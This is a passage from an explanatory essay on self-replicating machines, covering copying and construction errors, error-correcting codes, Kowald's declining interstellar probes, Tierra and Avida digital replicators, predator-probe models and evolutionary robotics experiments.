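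Scrambling also makes errors more harmful. If u is 10⁻⁹ and the machine doesn't repair errors, 63% of successors will be sterile. A machine that makes two successors and then stops working will leave only 0.74 fertile ones on average, so the lineage dies out. In practice, the machine would have to correct errors in the encrypted text first and rely on scrambling for any that remain.

Encryption can also protect against deliberate changes to the description. Freitas and Merkle report that the physicist Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting part of the guidelines and compared it to protecting a cell from viruses. But anyone who has the key can edit the description and encrypt it again, and Jacobstein (2006) warned in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that a skilled and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls.

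### Can copying be made error-free?

Much of the argument about copying errors comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no cautious civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a mutated probe might reproduce without limit. The physicist Frank Tipler had already suggested that engineers could design the machines so that any mutated copy would be stillborn. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, agrees with Tipler and thinks a simple checksum might be enough. He points out that the world's computers copy a vast amount of data with hardly any undetected errors.

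Wiley also compares mutated probes to cancer. Exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime. He concludes that the risk of a "cancerous" probe should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, even before engineers improve on biology. But this assumes that copying a probe is at least as safe as dividing a cell, which is what is in dispute. His point about computers is much better evidence.

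Ellery makes the strongest claims for error-correcting codes. In his 2022 paper, he writes that they can raise fidelity "to arbitrary degrees", and in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he concludes that they eliminate the error catastrophe. In their joint paper, he and Eiben more cautiously allowed that codes might only slow evolution down, with errors appearing later if the population kept growing.

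For random errors that affect bits independently, the calculations above support Ellery and Wiley. Keeping five copies of the instructions and taking a majority vote among them would be enough for 282 billion machines, and better codes would leave a huge margin. The good objections concern errors that are not random or not independent.

The equipment that checks the copies can also fail. Von Neumann showed in 1956 that unreliable parts can make a reliable whole, provided that each part's error rate is below some limit. If a vote turns an error rate of ε into 3ε², then a rate of 1% becomes 0.03% after one round, about 3 in 10 million after two, and about 2 in 10 trillion after three. But this requires duplicating the voters too. If a single voter produces the final text and gets one bit in a trillion wrong, a description a billion bits long has about a one in a thousand chance of being faulty,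 no matter how many copies went into the vote.

This has happened in real hardware. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* cites a 2005 study by Sterpone and Violante of triple voting in reprogrammable chips, whose wiring is stored in memory. Up to 13% of the radiation errors could go uncorrected despite the voting, because they changed the wiring of the circuit meant to catch them. If 13% of copying errors escaped in the same way, a copier with u at 10⁻⁹ would still spoil about 12% of its billion-bit descriptions, so voting would help far less than the formula implies.

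Errors can also get in before the encoding or after the check. Suppose a parent decodes and repairs its description, holds the plain text in memory, and then encodes it again for the successor. If a bit flips while the text is in memory, the parent will calculate new check bits for the wrong text, and every later check will pass. The parent can avoid this by copying the encoded text directly, or by comparing the result with a hash that it didn't calculate itself.

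A subtler objection is that selection won't keep the checking equipment accurate. Selection removes a weakness only if machines with that weakness leave fewer successors. If the codes work so well that errors almost never get through, a machine with a slightly worse decoder will reproduce as well as the rest. Decoders could then deteriorate for many generations, until errors became common enough to do harm. Biologists call the equivalent limit on copying accuracy in living things the drift barrier. Very roughly, in a population of a million, selection can't do much about an error that affects one copy in a million.

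This objection is weaker for machines than for organisms. The codes also protect the part of the description that specifies the decoder, so that part shouldn't change as long as the codes work. The deterioration would have to start elsewhere, such as in a badly built decoder. Engineers also don't have to wait for selection, because they can test a decoder by giving it deliberately damaged text and checking whether it repairs the damage.

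No self-replicating robot exists in which to measure copying errors, but researchers have measured them in crystals made of DNA tiles, which copy a short pattern as they grow. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* recounts a 2012 report by Schulman, Yurke and Winfree that each bit was copied correctly 99.98% of the time, yet only 78% of the four-bit patterns were still right after two generations. If random copying errors explain the whole loss, each pattern must have been copied about 300 times, which is plausible because the crystal copies the pattern with every new layer. The crystals had nothing like the codes described above, so the experiment tests the fidelity formula better than it tests Ellery's claim.

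Copying the instructions perfectly does not prevent errors in manufacturing. In a 2022 paper, Ellery treats Axel Kowald's argument about failing probes as one about accumulated mutations, and answers it with error-correcting codes. But in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), Kowald is concerned with inaccurate cutting, weighing and welding, and stresses that a lineage can deteriorate this way "without a single bit being changed". The 2025 paper addresses manufacturing separately and suggests precise measurement and calibration. Those might work, but a machine that builds its own measuring instruments can make them slightly inaccurate.

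## Errors in the machinery that does the building

Ribosomes, the machines that make proteins in every living cell, also make the dozens of proteins needed for new ribosomes. Orgel (1963), in *The Maintenance of the Accuracy of Protein Synthesis*, argued that their mistakes could compound even if the cell's DNA stayed perfect. If a ribosome makes a faulty protein for a new ribosome, the new one may be less accurate and make more faulty proteins for the next.

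In a lineage of robots, the equivalent might be a lathe with worn bearings that cuts slightly worse bearings for the next lathe. In a *construction error catastrophe*, imprecise machines build still less precise ones until building fails. Eigen's error threshold doesn't apply here, because it concerns copying errors. General imprecision is enough to cause the decline, even without a defect that reproduces its own shape, like Phoenix's bent arm.

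Orgel first assumed that each generation adds errors in proportion to those already present, which makes them grow exponentially however small the proportion. He corrected this in 1970, because the errors can also level off (Harley 1979, *Aging, Protein Synthesis, and Mistranslation in Cultured Human Cells*).

### When errors settle and when they run away

The corrected argument fits in one line:

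next error = a + b × present error

Here a is the error that even a perfect parent would introduce, and b is the fraction of the parent's own error that reappears in its successor. "Error" can be any measure of how far a machine falls short of its description, such as the share of its parts out of tolerance. In the examples of robot arms that started 2 mm too long, a was zero and b was 0.5, 1 or 1.5. The table starts from a perfect founder and sets a at 1%.

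| Generation | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1.75% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 1.94% | 5% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 10% | 26% |
| 15 | 2.0% | 15% | 72% |

With b at 0.5, the error settles at 2%, because each generation loses half of the 2% it inherits and adds 1% of new error (a). In general, the error settles at a/(1 − b) if b is below 1, and never settles if b is 1 or more. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, use the same equation for ribosomes and give the same threshold. In the equation, the error can grow without limit, but a real machine would stop working before its error reached 100%.

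Suppose each generation multiplies the error it inherits by b and adds new error a. If b is above 1, more careful work alone won't stop the error from growing. With b at 1.2, halving a from 1% to 0.5% delays failure by only three or four generations. If b is below 1, the error levels off, but it may still be too high for the machine to work. With a at 1%, the error settles at 10% if b is 0.9 and at 100% if b is 0.99, so a machine that stops working at 10% error needs b to be below 0.9.

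Geoffrey Hoffmann in 1974, and Thomas Kirkwood and Robin Holliday in 1975, replaced this simple picture with models based on how ribosomes work. They found the same two outcomes, as *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* explains. Ribosomes above a critical accuracy settle at a stable error rate, while those below it get worse until the cell can no longer make proteins.

In a real machine, b could also rise as the machine gets worse, since a slightly loose joint might do little harm and a very loose one a lot. Suppose the successor's error is 1%, plus half of the parent's error, plus five times the square of the parent's error (with errors written as fractions, so 2% is 0.02). The lineage's error then settles at about 2.8% if the first machine's error is below about 7.2%. If any machine's error is above that threshold, its descendants get steadily worse. One bad batch of parts could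 therefore push a machine past the threshold and ruin its branch of the lineage, even after a thousand stable generations.

Cells seem to be on the stable side of the threshold. They put the wrong amino acid into a protein about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 positions, according to *Evolution of Robustness to Protein Mistranslation by Accelerated Protein Turnover*. Errors in making proteins are 1,000 to 100,000 times more common than errors in copying DNA. No cell has a perfect set of proteins, yet cells have been making ribosomes with imperfect ribosomes for billions of years.

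Biologists took up Orgel's idea as a theory of ageing, although he hadn't proposed it as one, and looked for rising error rates in old cells. Harley starved human cells of the amino acid histidine to make them commit more errors, then used a computer model to estimate their normal error rate. The estimate was about 1.1 errors per 10,000 histidine positions in both young and old cells. Closer to a direct test of b is an experiment he cites in which bacteria made far more errors than usual without any catastrophe.

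Zheng and colleagues agree that most such studies found no increase in errors with age, but think the methods may have been too crude to detect one. In their own experiment, replacing one yeast gene with another strain's version reduced errors by about 8% and lengthened the cells' lives by about 9%. So accuracy may well affect lifespan, but this doesn't show that errors lead to ever more errors.

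### Kowald's declining probes

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald proposes that self-replicating probes build worse and worse copies until they can't build any. He wanted to explain why NASA's Dawn spacecraft found no sign of alien machines when it visited Vesta and Ceres, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt. He thinks the belt is a likely place for such a probe to stop and build copies.

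In his model, a probe's quality starts at 1 and falls by 5% each generation, so after n generations it is 0.95^n. A probe below 0.1 can't reproduce. Since 0.95^44 is 0.105 and 0.95^45 is 0.099, reproduction stops at the 45th generation. Each generation travels 5 light years, so the probes never reach 225 light years from home.

The probes also slow down long before they stop. Kowald sets the time to build a successor at 425/(quality − 0.1) years, which is 500 years in the first generation, about 850 in the tenth and almost 15,000 in the 40th. Travel at 1% of the speed of light adds 500 years per generation. The first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. If quality did not decline, the probes would cover 225 light years in 45,000 years.

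The 5% is arbitrary, and the result is very sensitive to it. With a 1% loss per generation, the line lasts 230 generations and travels about 1,150 light years. With a 0.01% loss, it lasts about 23,000 generations and travels about 115,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way.

A more serious problem appears when the model is written in terms of error. If a parent's error is e, its quality is 1 − e and its successor's quality is 0.95(1 − e). The successor's error is then

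1 − 0.95(1 − e) = 0.05 + 0.95e

This is the earlier formula with a = 0.05 and b = 0.95. Because b is below 1, the errors level off, but at 0.05/(1 − 0.95), which is 100%. Any other fixed percentage loss gives the same result, because a and b then add up to 1.

So the model assumes that successors correct none of the error they inherit. If each successor instead corrected just 1% of the error it would otherwise inherit, b would fall to 0.9405 and the error would settle at 84%, leaving quality at about 16%. Probes of that quality would take about 7,100 years to build a copy, but they would never stop reproducing. If each successor corrected half of the inherited error, quality would settle at about 90%.

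Kowald calls this a toy model and accepts that engineers could in principle design a stable probe, since living cells are stable replicators. His explanation for the absence of probes in the asteroid belt therefore also depends on the argument that nobody would want to build a stable one.

### Would designers choose too little accuracy?

Even without any decline, the probes need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away. Kowald guesses that intelligent aliens live a few thousand years at most, and he doubts they would pay for results that arrive so long after their deaths. They would care more about how quickly the first few generations of probes could reproduce.

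Building is slow at very low accuracy, because badly made equipment works inefficiently, and at very high accuracy, because it requires more rejected parts, more inspections and a larger machine. Reproduction is fastest at an intermediate accuracy, which Kowald places below the level that a stable lineage needs. Designers might accept slightly slower reproduction to get a few extra generations, but he thinks they would always stop short of the accuracy needed for stability.

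His graph of this trade-off has no numbers, so the claim that the fastest design is unstable is an assumption. His figures for the declining probe allow a rough test. Suppose a stable probe takes 550 years to build each successor, 10% longer than the declining probe takes in its first generation. The declining probe takes 561 years in its third generation and 631 in its fifth. The stable design is ahead by the fifth generation, 25 light years from home and about 5,300 years after launch. But if stability adds 50% to the building time, the stable design doesn't get ahead until 70 light years out, after about 17,500 years.

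Designers who live a few thousand years might reasonably accept the 10%, but probably not the 50%. Nobody knows how large the penalty for accuracy would be in such a machine, so the argument may or may not hold for a particular group of designers. To explain why there are no probes anywhere in the solar system, though, it has to hold for *every* civilisation close enough to have reached us, including any that are unusually patient or like to overbuild. Kowald lists "fascination for space exploration" among the things that would affect the choice.

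### Keeping a parent's errors out of its successor

Calibration against an external reference, such as the separate gauge that would keep a bent arm from building more bent arms, brings b close to zero, leaving little more than a. The tools don't need calibrating every generation. With a at 1% and b at 1.2, the error reaches 26% in the tenth generation, so recalibrating every ten generations keeps it from rising above that.

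A gauge used to check parts has to come from outside the lineage, or its own copying errors will accumulate. Suppose each generation copies its gauge from its parent's, with an error of 0.01 mm per copy. After 100 generations, the gauge will typically be off by about 0.1 mm if the errors are random, and by 1 mm if they all go in the same direction. Machines far from home could instead use a natural standard, such as the wavelength of light emitted by a particular kind of atom. Their instruments would still have errors, but each generation would calibrate them against the same kind of atom instead of its parent's instruments.

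Some methods don't need a reference. Machinists can make flat plates by working three of them against each other in pairs. Two plates can fit together if one is domed and the other hollow, but three plates can fit in every pairing only if all of them are flat. A workshop can therefore make a plate flatter than anything it started with, so a machine's inaccuracy doesn't have to limit the accuracy of what it builds.

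Inspectors can also reject bad parts, so that most errors waste material instead of passing to the next machine. Suppose 5% of parts are bad and inspection catches 99% of those. A machine with 1,000 parts would have about 50 bad ones without inspection, but with it would have one about half the time. If the parent's tools wear until half of the parts they make are bad, its successor still has only about ten bad parts, but the parent has to make about twice as many parts as it uses. This is the sort of burden that Kowald has in mind. The calculation assumes that the inspection equipment doesn't wear out along with the tools.

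Cells also reject bad parts. *Evolution of Robustness to Protein Mistranslation by Accelerated Protein Turnover* reports that most of their faulty proteins either go to the cell's disposal machinery or clump together. Harley describes another way Orgel thought cells might avoid a buildup of errors. If the proteins that do the building stopped working after any error, a faulty ribosome couldn't make more faulty ribosomes. For robots, this would mean designing critical parts to stop working entirely when they are out of tolerance, rather than keep working badly.

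Orgel doubted that such mechanisms would be enough for cells, and thought that selection among whole cells was more important. Kowald's model has no equivalent selection among machines, because all probes in a generation have the same quality. Real probes would vary, and if each parent built several successors, the better ones could keep the line going after the worse ones had failed.

### Self-correcting assembly at MIT

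Machines can also check each connection as they make it. Saul Griffith, Dan Goldwater and Joseph Jacobson of MIT published an experiment with such machines in *Nature* in 2005. Earlier replicators needed people to supply their parts in a fixed order, but in this experiment the parts arrived at random.

In *Growing Machines* (Griffith, 2004), the parts were flat plastic tiles 5 cm across. Each had a battery, a small processor, two latches, and a coil on every side for exchanging signals with its neighbours. About 40 tiles floated on an air table while jets of air knocked them into each other. Software made each tile either "green" or "yellow".

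The researchers put in a string of five tiles, ordered green, green, yellow, yellow, green. Soft Machines' *Self-replicating (macro-)bots* explains that copying then took two steps. A loose tile latched on if it hit the right place at the right angle, and the tiles then checked the match and separated if it was wrong. A tile accepted a message only if it had the right format, passed a parity check and arrived twice in a row, which guarded against garbled signals. By the end of the run Griffith describes, the table held the original string and three copies.

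Staedter (2005), in *Machines Behave Like DNA*, reports that strings of five tiles in two colours came out perfect every time with error correction on, but only 3% of the time with it off. A random string has a 1 in 32 probability of matching, so 3% is about what chance would give.

The improvement is large, but Staedter doesn't say how many trials were run. Three perfect five-tile copies require only 15 correct tiles, which a process with a 10% error rate per tile would achieve about one time in five. Longer strings would be a much harder test. With a 1% error rate per tile, about 95% of five-tile strings would be perfect, but only about one in 23,000 strings of 1,000 tiles would be.

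Checking also took time. In related experiments, Griffith had tiles assemble into flat blocks. With checking, the blocks grew without gaps, but slowly, and matching the colours as well roughly doubled the time. Tiles with their batteries disconnected joined fastest, but they formed irregular clumps with holes, which were useless. This fits Kowald's view that greater accuracy reduces speed.

The clumps formed because the latches lock by default and need power to open. Griffith chose this design to save battery power but acknowledged that it wasn't failsafe, since a tile that loses power can't release a wrong neighbour. The checking can be simple, though. Levine (2005), in *Machines making other machines*, calls the full set of rules surprisingly small, which should make it easier to test.

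The experiment didn't test a construction error catastrophe, because people made all the tiles and recharged, repaired and reprogrammed them. A string passed on only its order of colours, so a worn latch in the original had no effect on the latches in the copies. Measuring b would require a machine that makes its own latches.

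## When inherited errors lead to evolution

Inherited errors can degrade a lineage, but they can also produce machines that reproduce better than the original. Freitas and Merkle list three conditions for this, which go back to Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster. Machines must multiply, their successors must resemble them, and the resemblance must be imperfect, so that variants appear. Some of the variation must also affect how many successors a machine leaves, or natural selection cannot occur.

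The Morris worm met only the first two conditions, since its copies were practically identical. Kowald's probes get worse over the generations, but those in the same generation are equally good, so none outbreeds the others.

Most errors only do damage. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) calls ordinary machine code "brittle" because so few of the possible programs work that a random change almost always ruins one that does. Selection can still improve the machines when helpful errors are rare. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 leave a machine unable to reproduce and the other one lets it reproduce faster. The 999 are never passed on, while the helpful error spreads because machines that have it make more copies.

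### What selection favours

Suppose each machine makes two successors and then stops working, but one machine in a million has an error that lets it make three. If its successors inherit the error, the faulty machines will outnumber the rest after 35 generations. If the error increases the number of successors by only 10%, this takes 145 generations.

A fault that disables a limit on reproduction is an even bigger advantage. Suppose a million machines stop reproducing when their builders send a signal, but one machine with a broken receiver continues. If its descendants double in each generation, they will match the other million in number after 20 generations. A machine with a broken generation counter would have the same advantage. This can happen without the machines having goals of their own, and the builders' wishes affect the outcome only if they affect which machines reproduce.

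The environment determines which variants do well. In Tierra, Ray could choose how the system shared processor time among the competing programs. Equal shares favoured short programs, which have less to copy. When he gave long programs extra time, they usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run they passed 23,000, although he had set no target length.

### What makes a design evolvable

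A design is evolvable if some small changes to it leave a machine that still works and reproduces. If every change would stop the machine from reproducing, it could multiply forever without evolving.

The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler argued that this requirement is hard to meet. In a summary reproduced in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, he says that an evolvable system must regularly tolerate uncoordinated changes and remain competitive after each one. Organisms can do this, but machines usually can't. For example, an engineer who replaces a quarter-inch pipe with a half-inch one also has to change the fittings, valves and supports. If the machine's description lists each of these parts separately, an error that widens only the pipe produces a machine that leaks.

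The arithmetic supports Drexler when changes have to occur together. With the same billion-bit description, an error rate of one in a billion per bit, and 282 billion copies, any particular one-bit change will turn up in about 282 copies. The chance that even one copy has a particular *pair* of changes is only about 3 in 10 million. So if the wider pipe is fatal without the wider valve, the lineage will almost certainly never get both.

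But the description might give the pipe's diameter only once, and the constructor could calculate the rest, so one change would widen everything together. Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* raises this objection to Drexler, pointing out that evolution acts on the genome, not the body. Engineers already use design software that works this way, so a machine with a rigid, mechanical body could still have an evolvable description.

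For the same reason, Freitas and Merkle suggest using a blueprint instead of von Neumann's list of building steps, in which one early change can alter the whole machine.

A machine that learns can create variation without any copying error. If it passes on what it has learned, its successors inherit the changes, and error-correcting codes will protect those changes as well as they protect the original instructions. Freitas and Merkle therefore consider a replicator less safe if it can learn from more sources or pass on more of its memory.

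Exchanging instructions also speeds up evolution, because it can combine useful changes from different lines of descent. Without exchange, a single line would have to acquire them all itself. For this reason, Ralph Merkle recommended in 1989 that designers leave sex out of artificial replicators. He noted that even bacteria swap DNA.

### Designing machines that cannot evolve

Freitas and Merkle want replicators that produce the same design generation after generation. They recommend accurate copying, no exchange of instructions, and a description of fixed length, which leaves no room for extra instructions. They would also give up von Neumann's universal constructor. Von Neumann needed a machine that could build almost anything because he wanted it to evolve, but a factory machine only needs to build itself and its products.

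Drexler concluded that engineers could build a self-replicating system from nanomachinery without making it capable of evolution. Giving it that capability "would be a distinct and challenging goal". Yudkowsky's reason to expect this is that human designers jump across large areas of possible designs and end up with precise arrangements that break easily. He doesn't treat it as a guarantee, and asks whether anyone has audited the design against likely errors.

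Such an audit could get large. A billion-bit description has a billion possible one-bit changes, which engineers might be able to test in simulation if each test is quick. It also has about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible pairs of changes, far too many to test one by one.

Brittleness also protects less well against errors that remove a limit than against errors that add an ability. If a machine's limit on reproduction is a separate component, an error that disables it leaves a working machine that reproduces more than the others, just as a car with a broken speed limiter still drives. Many different errors could disable the limit, whereas a new ability might need one particular change. At an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit, a particular one-bit change has only about a 0.03% chance of appearing in any of 282 billion copies. But if changing any one of 10,000 bits would disable the limit, about three of those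 copies will have lost it on average.

Good error-correcting codes would prevent nearly all of these errors. Engineers could also build the limit into something the machine needs in order to reproduce, so that an error that breaks the limit also stops the machine from reproducing.

### Parasites in Tierra

Ray started his runs with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. He had written it to help debug the system and hadn't designed it to evolve in any particular direction. Once the 60,000-instruction memory was 80% full, the system killed programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that had caused the most errors. It also flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions the programs copied, so roughly 3 to 8% of the first program's copies contained a copying error.

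One of these errors created a parasite. The program finds its parts by searching for short markers. The marker 1100 is at the start of the copying routine, and 1110 is at the end of the program. When a single flipped bit turns 1100 into 1110, the program measures itself only as far as the copying routine. It gets a length of 45 instructions instead of 80, and copies only those first 45 into its successor.

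The successor has no copying routine, so it can't reproduce alone. But Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it. When the short program searches for 1100, it finds a nearby program's copying routine and uses that. Parasites like this have much less to copy, so they outcompete the full-length programs until those become scarce, and then most of the parasites die too.

Other programs, 79 instructions long, became resistant to the parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite overcame the resistance. Ray also found "hyper-parasites", which captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and gave rise to programs that could reproduce only next to similar programs. 27-instruction "cheaters" then exploited this cooperation.

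The parasites are good evidence that a copying error can produce successful behaviour that nobody planned. They also support the worry about lost parts, because the first parasite gained its advantage by losing almost half of its instructions.

We can learn less about ordinary software from Tierra, because Ray designed its language to be evolvable. It has only 32 instructions, none of which include numbers. The programming game Core Wars has about ten basic instructions, but Ray counts around 10¹¹ once he includes the numbers attached to them. Tierra's markers also let a program find code that has moved, whereas most machine code uses exact addresses. In Taylor's analysis, the operating system supplies parts of the reproduction process, and errors in a program can't damage those parts.

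Ray thought ordinary computer viruses and worms were unlikely to evolve. He still kept his own evolving programs on a virtual computer, partly because they could be hard to eradicate from real ones.

Evolution could also destroy a community. Two communities died out soon after their most common programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray hadn't lowered the error rate, so a program of the new length would have had about 0.3 to 1.4 copying errors on average. He suspected that the programs had "melted". Eigen's threshold predicts this kind of failure when a description gets longer and the error rate stays the same.

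### Random replicators in Avida

LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, tested whether programs that can copy themselves can usually evolve as well. They used Avida, a system similar to Tierra in which each program is a string of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Researchers usually start Avida with a hand-written program, so its success might reflect the programmer's choices. LaBar and his colleagues instead generated 3 billion random programs, a billion each with 8, 15 and 30 instructions. Of these, 170 could reproduce and had offspring that could also reproduce, or about one in 18 million.

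LaBar and colleagues used each of the 170 programs to start ten populations of 3,600 programs, which evolved for 1,000 generations. Each new copy had about a 10% chance of a changed instruction and a smaller chance of gaining or losing one. Only faster reproduction gave a program an advantage. About 97% of the 170 at least doubled their fitness. LaBar and colleagues call the other 3%, or about five programs, "evolutionary sterile", though these could still reproduce and some may have improved by a smaller amount.

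A second experiment rewarded programs for performing logical operations such as NOT and AND. All 58 random replicators with 15 instructions evolved the ability to perform at least one operation in at least one of ten runs. The equally long standard hand-written program did so in only one run, the worst result of the group.

That fits the claim that human designs are harder to evolve, but it is only one program. There may also be a trade-off between kinds of evolvability. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015) searched a billion of the random programs again, this time requiring offspring to be the same length as their parents. They found 75 replicators, nearly all of which used one of two copying methods. Programs with one method were better at evolving faster reproduction, and those with the other were better at evolving new abilities.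 A machine that is bad at evolving new abilities might therefore be good at evolving faster reproduction, which is more worrying in a self-replicating machine.

Poor copying didn't prevent evolution either. Only 22 of the 75 could copy themselves exactly. The other 53 made the same mistakes every time, even with random errors switched off, but some of their descendants eventually copied themselves exactly.

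The 97% figure probably overstates how evolvable an engineered robot would be. Random searches tend to find replicators where working programs are most common, so those replicators are likely to have many similar programs that also work, but an engineer doesn't pick a design at random. Avida's designers also built it for studying evolution, and its programs don't have to make motors or computer chips.

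### Evolved designs and neural networks

Freitas and Merkle warn that designs produced by an evolutionary algorithm may lose the protection of brittleness. The algorithm makes small changes to a design and keeps those that work well, so the finished design comes from a long chain of working designs, each only slightly different from the one before. Copying errors also make small changes, so they are more likely to produce another working machine. Engineers who deliberately evolve robots depend on this property.

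A neural network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The usual training methods change the weights slightly many times, which works only if a slight change in the weights usually causes only a slight change in behaviour. So a robot controlled by a neural network could inherit many small errors in its weights and still work.

Some errors in a weight are large, however. Computers often store a weight as 32 bits. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the least significant bit changes it by less than one ten-millionth, while flipping the most significant bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The robot's constructor and copier can also be brittle even if its controller tolerates errors.

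Checking the weights against a cryptographic hash would restore the protection, but only for a fixed network. If robots keep learning and pass their new weights to their successors, the check will reject any weights that learning has changed. Engineers would then have to approve each new set of weights or leave the weights out of the check. Unchecked weights would meet all the conditions for evolution if they affected how fast the robots reproduced.

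### Mutated interstellar probes

Interstellar probes are an extreme case because they could make billions of copies far from anyone able to stop them. In March 1982, Physics Today published several replies to Tipler under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. In one, the physicist Gregory Benford wrote that the probes would mutate because no template can guarantee a perfect copy and cosmic rays would keep altering them. He added that they might compete with their makers for raw materials, or even return to destroy life on the home planet. He thought a wise society would keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light years).

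Three other readers, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, predicted that the probes would eventually stop recognising each other and take each other apart for materials. They argued that an infallible repair system would need infinite energy. But Tipler's plan doesn't require infallible repair. It requires only that errors be rare and that mutant probes fail to function.

Forgan (2019) points out in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* that civilisations aren't unified, so a small group could launch such probes despite a ban. This weakens Sagan and Newman's view that cautious civilisations would refuse to build them. Wiley says that an advanced probe would be intelligent enough to notice when its offspring was dangerously abnormal. A parent might catch a new error this way, but it might not notice a fault that it has too.

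In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutated probes might prey on the others and keep their numbers down. Forgan tested this with a model of 500 stars, each able to support 20,000 ordinary probes. Ordinary probes use local resources to multiply, while predators multiply only by consuming ordinary probes. Both kinds spread from star to star.

In most of Forgan's runs the populations rise and fall, and in the simpler ones they level off. For a single star, his equations balance at about 1,000 ordinary probes and 430 predators. The predators remove 95% of the ordinary probes that the star could support, but across 500 stars about half a million would remain. Predators can't wipe out the ordinary probes because they starve when their prey becomes scarce. Forgan concludes that predators wouldn't explain why nobody has seen any probes.

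Wiley doubts that predators could catch up. The ordinary probes spread outward as fast as they can, and a predator that appears behind them also has to stop and reproduce. Its descendants could catch the leading probes only once those probes reached the edge of the galaxy.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that a probe which starts consuming other probes can presumably still mine asteroids. If x is the number of original probes and y the number of mutated ones, their model is:

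dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here α is the growth rate of the originals, β is how fast the mutants destroy them, and δ is how much the mutants gain by doing so. B is the rate at which originals mutate, and γ is the mutants' death rate. The new term, Ay, is the growth that mutants get from ordinary resources. If A is greater than γ, the mutants keep multiplying even with nothing to prey on.

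In the paper's main example, α is 1, β is 0.5 and B is 0.01, so the originals decline whenever y is above 1.98. With A at 0.95 and γ at 0.2, the mutants grow at a rate of at least 0.75, so y soon passes that level and stays above it. The originals disappear, and the predatory mutants keep spreading about as fast as the originals would have. In Forgan's model, predators limit the original population without replacing it.

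Chen and colleagues also consider a "kill code" that shuts down any probe that has changed too much to recognise the originals as its own kind. They advise against it, because linking self-recognition to the search for resources makes it more likely that one error will affect both. The result could be a predator that consumes only the originals and holds the population down. They count this as a failure because they want the probes to keep multiplying, though someone worried about runaway probes might prefer that outcome. But the warning about linked systems also applies to a limit that engineers have tied to reproduction, since an error might alter both without stopping the machine.

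Both models assume that a working predator appears, without an estimate of how likely that is. If the probes already recycle old probes for parts, one might become a predator just by losing the ability to recognise a working probe. If they can only process rock, a predator would also need equipment for taking apart metal and electronics, which would probably require many coordinated changes of the kind Drexler thinks random errors almost never produce.

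## Robots that design robots

A robot or AI model that designs the next robot can change many parts together in a single generation, unlike a random copying error. It usually uses a test to score each design and tell good ones from bad. If a fault raises the score, the design process keeps the fault.

### How to breed a robot

Researchers in *evolutionary robotics* improve robots by repeated variation and selection, mostly in simulation. With physical robots, the process has five steps, roughly as Eiben, Ellers and colleagues describe in *Robot Evolution* (2021):

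1. Engineers choose a code for robot descriptions, such as a list of numbers that gives the type and position of each part.
2. A computer makes new descriptions by randomly changing an old one (*mutation*) or joining pieces of two old ones (*crossover*).
3. A machine or a person builds the robot that each description specifies.
4. Each robot attempts a task and receives a score.
5. The computer picks mostly high-scoring robots and returns to step 2 with their descriptions.

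The rule for calculating the score is called the *fitness function*. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this kind of selection to a breeder mating the fastest horses. People decide what counts as success here, unlike in Tierra, where nobody picked the winners. The robots don't need to be able to reproduce, because other machines do it for them.

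### The Cambridge mother robot

In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) carried out all five steps with real robots. Their "mother robot" is an industrial arm with a gripper and a hot-glue nozzle. It takes cubes from a rack and glues one to five of them together. Some cubes are plain wood and 3 cm wide. The others are 6 cm wide and contain a battery, a small computer and a motor that swings one face back and forth.

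The description has one "gene" for each cube. A gene gives the type of cube, how to turn it, where to glue it and, if it has a motor, how far and when the motor swings. The arm follows these instructions in order, then carries the finished robot to a test area. A camera measures how far the robot gets from its starting point in 8 seconds (4 seconds in the last two runs). The robot's score is that distance divided by the time.

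Each generation had ten robots. The best ones went into the next generation unchanged, and the computer filled the other places by mutation or, less often, crossover. Robots with higher scores were more likely to become parents. Five runs of ten generations each produced 500 robots. The University of Cambridge's *On the origin of (robot) species* reports that each robot took about ten minutes to design, build and test.

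The table gives the average speed of the three fastest robots in the first and last generations.

| Run | Conditions | First generation | Last generation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard floor | 1.6 cm/s | 2.9 cm/s | 1.8 times |
| 2 | Carpet | 1.3 cm/s | 2.9 cm/s | 2.2 times |
| 3 | Carpet, fixed motor settings | 3.1 cm/s | 6.2 cm/s | 2.0 times |
| 4 | Soft foam | 2.8 cm/s | 6.7 cm/s | 2.4 times |
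| 5 | Soft foam, starting from earlier good designs | 5.0 cm/s | 7.2 cm/s | 1.4 times |

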